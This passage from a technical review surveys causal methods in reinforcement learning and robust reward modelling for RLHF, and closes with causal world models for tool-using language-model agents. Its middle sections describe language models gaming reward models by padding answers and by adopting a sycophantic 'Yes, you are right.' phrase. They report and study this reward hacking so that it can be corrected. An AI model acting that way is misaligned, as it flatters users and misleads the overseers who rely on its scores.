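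Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned numbers match the true variables up to their order and units. Every variable needs an action that changes it noticeably in some situation, and each action's effect must appear in only one learned number. The paper only conjectures that the third task produces this sparsity.

The experiments used images from the small grid worlds Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey. To measure recovery, the researchers predicted each true variable from each learned one and computed R², the share of variance explained. Perfect recovery would give an R² of 1 for matching pairs and, if the true variables were independent, 0 for all other pairs. ACF outperformed the earlier methods in all three worlds, but its recovery in DoorKey was far from perfect.

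| Version of ACF, DoorKey | R² for matching pairs | Highest R² with another variable, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the action comparison | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Without picking the next state | 0.199 | 0.103 |

The action comparison, the paper's main idea, adds 0.057 to the matching score, which is less than the score varies between runs that don't use it. Most of the recovery seems to come from the rest of the design.

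ACF also failed to recover the door's vertical position, which stays fixed throughout an episode. A competing method that looks for sparse dependences among state variables partly recovered the door's position. The agent has to see the door to open it, so the door's position, like the traffic light, matters even though the agent can't control it.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, as sorting the information in a learned state into four types and keeping only the type that is both controllable and relevant to reward.

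| | Relevant to reward | Irrelevant to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | soil moisture | a puddle that watering leaves on the floor |
| Not controllable | weather | dashboard lamp |

ACF is designed to give soil and puddle separate variables without using the reward. Denoised MDPs need the reward to tell the two apart, but they don't have to separate the variables within each type. Taken literally, their rule discards the weather, so it has the same weakness as CDL's rule, which could drop the traffic light. The 2024 paper, which proposes a competing method, reports that Denoised MDPs separated relevant from irrelevant information but performed inconsistently and only moderately well when images contained distractions.

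### How a reward model comes to reward length

Text raises the problem in a different place, the reward. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Since nobody can score every answer by hand, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Under the usual Bradley-Terry assumption, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is

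P(y₁ preferred | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any difference z into a probability. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose half of all answers are good, 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones are long, and the reward model judges content correctly 90% of the time. Among answers whose content looks good, 97% of the long ones really are good, compared with 69% of the short ones. The most accurate predictor therefore gives extra points for length. Once the language model starts padding its answers to score higher, length stops being evidence of quality. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden common cause affects both length and quality. Adjusting for this dependence reduced the learned weight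 on length to about zero.

Human raters may also simply like long answers. Either way, more comparisons of the same kind will not remove the bias.

### Swapping answers between prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for "robust reward model", draw a causal graph with two routes from a pair of answers to the preference label C. One passes through S, which measures how well the answers serve the prompt. The other passes through A, which stands for artifacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, and does not depend on the prompt. They want to remove the arrow from A to C, which would imply

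A ⊥ C | S

and A ⊥ C | (Y₁, Y₂), where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two answers. The second condition says little if the answers determine the artifact exactly, as they do with length, because it then holds with or without the arrow.

Ordinary training doesn't always reveal whether the arrow exists, because when S and A are perfectly correlated, a model that uses either one fits the labels equally well. Liu and colleagues therefore add comparisons with answers borrowed from other prompts. They always label an answer to the right prompt as better than a borrowed one, and label two borrowed answers as tied. Long, neatly formatted answers now often lose because they answer the wrong question.

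This could have produced 14 extra comparisons for each original one. The researchers sampled half of them and kept those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong, which enlarged the training set from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. They claim that the additions remove the arrow from A to C, but the original comparisons remain in the data, and the longer answer wins about 60% of them. It is safer to say that the method dilutes the bias.

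| | Ordinary reward model | Robust reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Win rate against GPT-4, best of 64 answers | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Average length of the chosen answers, in characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |

The answers became much shorter and won more often, even without the adjustment for length. Two later papers repeated the comparison with their own training data and the same base model, Gemma-2-9B. They reproduced the average gain but not the gains in individual categories.

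| Change in RewardBench accuracy from swapping answers, in points | Average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | +3.5 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Repetition in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* | +1.3 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Repetition in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* | +1.3 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

The second repetition had to adapt the method to a reward model that does not normally allow ties, which may explain part of the difference.

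### Rewriting answers and penalising dependence

The first of these later papers, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), introduces a method called Crome. Its graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, C(A), such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, SP(A). Given the question Q, the true reward R* depends only on the causal attributes:

R* ⊥ SP(A) | Q, C(A)

A language model names the causal attributes, and nobody has to list the spurious ones. The model then rewrites answers to make one causal attribute at a time better or worse, and the better version is labeled as preferred. As in the earlier method, two answers are labeled a tie when paired with an irrelevant question. These ties also help with attributes that change as a side effect of the rewriting, such as length when an answer is made clearer.

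With a Gemma-2-9B model that compares answers in pairs, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary model and 82.5% for the answer-swapping method. Crome still scored 85.2% when a weaker language model did the rewriting. It was also more accurate than the answer-swapping method on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. Crome depends on the rewriting model's judgement of what makes an answer good, so errors in that judgement become part of the reward.

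A team at Meta and the University of Chicago left the data unchanged. In the graph used by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a spurious factor Z, such as length, influences the human label directly. They want the reward to stay the same if Z changes and everything unaffected by Z stays fixed. This would require two versions of each answer, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from it in their graph:

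f(x, y) ⊥ Z

where f is the reward model's output or internal representation. The method sorts answers into bins by length and penalises differences between the distributions of f in different bins.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it fails if quality and length share a cause. In the example above, a perfect reward model that ignores length would still give long answers an average of 0.8 and short ones 0.2, because more of the long ones are good. The penalty would apply to this model even though its scores are correct. A second version of the method partly avoids this problem by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

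The difference was large in an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected answer in the rest. With an ordinary reward model, the trained language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the second to 19.8%. On film reviews that mentioned music, however, the second version lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 55.7%, though it reduced the dependence on that topic. The first version raised accuracy to 88.4%.

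### Methods from 2026

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward relevance instead of penalising particular artifacts. In their graph, an answer results from the intention behind the prompt and from an artifact Z that is independent of both prompt and intention. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Each training prompt has four answers by different writers or models, so the decoder learns to rely on what the answers share. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer has little to do with the prompt. They include this error in the reward model's training objective.

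Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for answer swapping (averages weighted by category size). To test the effect of length directly, they lengthened good answers and then shortened them again without changing the content. The ordinary reward model preferred the shorter version only 24.6% of the time, while the new one preferred it 48.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a refusal to answer a harmful question can look off-topic.

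Other methods work inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts, which made its scores in mathematics less sensitive to answer length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) changes the activity of selected neurons while the reward model is in use, and can address several biases at once.

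### When length is part of quality

All of these methods require deciding which features are spurious, and it is doubtful whether length is one of them. Adding a worked example to an answer can make it both better and longer. Comparing only answers of equal length would then hide part of the example's benefit, just as adjusting for the greenhouse's moisture gauge hid part of the effect of watering.

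Data on human preferences often can't show whether people prefer an answer for its length or its substance. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two answers was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of comparisons. Annotators later judged new pairs in which the lengths were reversed, but this could not separate the two preferences either, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word limit may change more than the length.

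*One Bias After Another* (2026) offers a more precise target. A reward model may score long answers higher on average, but length should not affect the score when correctness is fixed. Mathematics questions are well suited to testing this because a correct answer can be one number or a page of working. For open-ended advice, it is much harder to say which content should stay fixed.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how penalising length anyway can go wrong. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with and without a penalty on each token (a word or part of one).

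| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test limited to those would have missed the damage. The penalty reduced one bias but increased overconfidence, probably because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

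The same paper shows that removing a correlation across all prompts can leave it in place within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. A language model chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation conditional on the prompt is the one that affects training.

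They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, because the outcome depends on which answers the language model produces after training. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. They recommend training a language model against the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers as well as their accuracy.

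### Causal models for language-model agents

Language models increasingly act through software tools, where they need to predict the effects of their actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that work with separate services for orders, payments, inventory and shipping. A world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, may learn from logs alone that payment comes before shipment without identifying why. Payment may authorise shipment, inventory may mediate the effect, or a hidden trigger may cause both. In the last case, an agent that makes a payment itself will not cause the order to ship.

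Song and Cai prove that if a back-door path remains unblocked, a world model trained on such logs has an error that more data cannot remove. The greenhouse operator's log has the same problem when it omits the weather.

The FedCausalCompose method lets the agent act within each service and uses the responses to learn how the services affect one another. It recovers these connections better as the actions cover more of them. The combined model can beat the best possible non-causal model if coverage is good enough and the models of the individual services are accurate enough.

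Causal structure helped most in structured tool environments, where each tool's description states what the tool requires and what it changes. In dialogue and narrative environments, agents often ignored a plain list of causal arrows unless a short cue made it relevant to the current decision. A language-model agent therefore needs a correct graph in a form that it will use when choosing an action.
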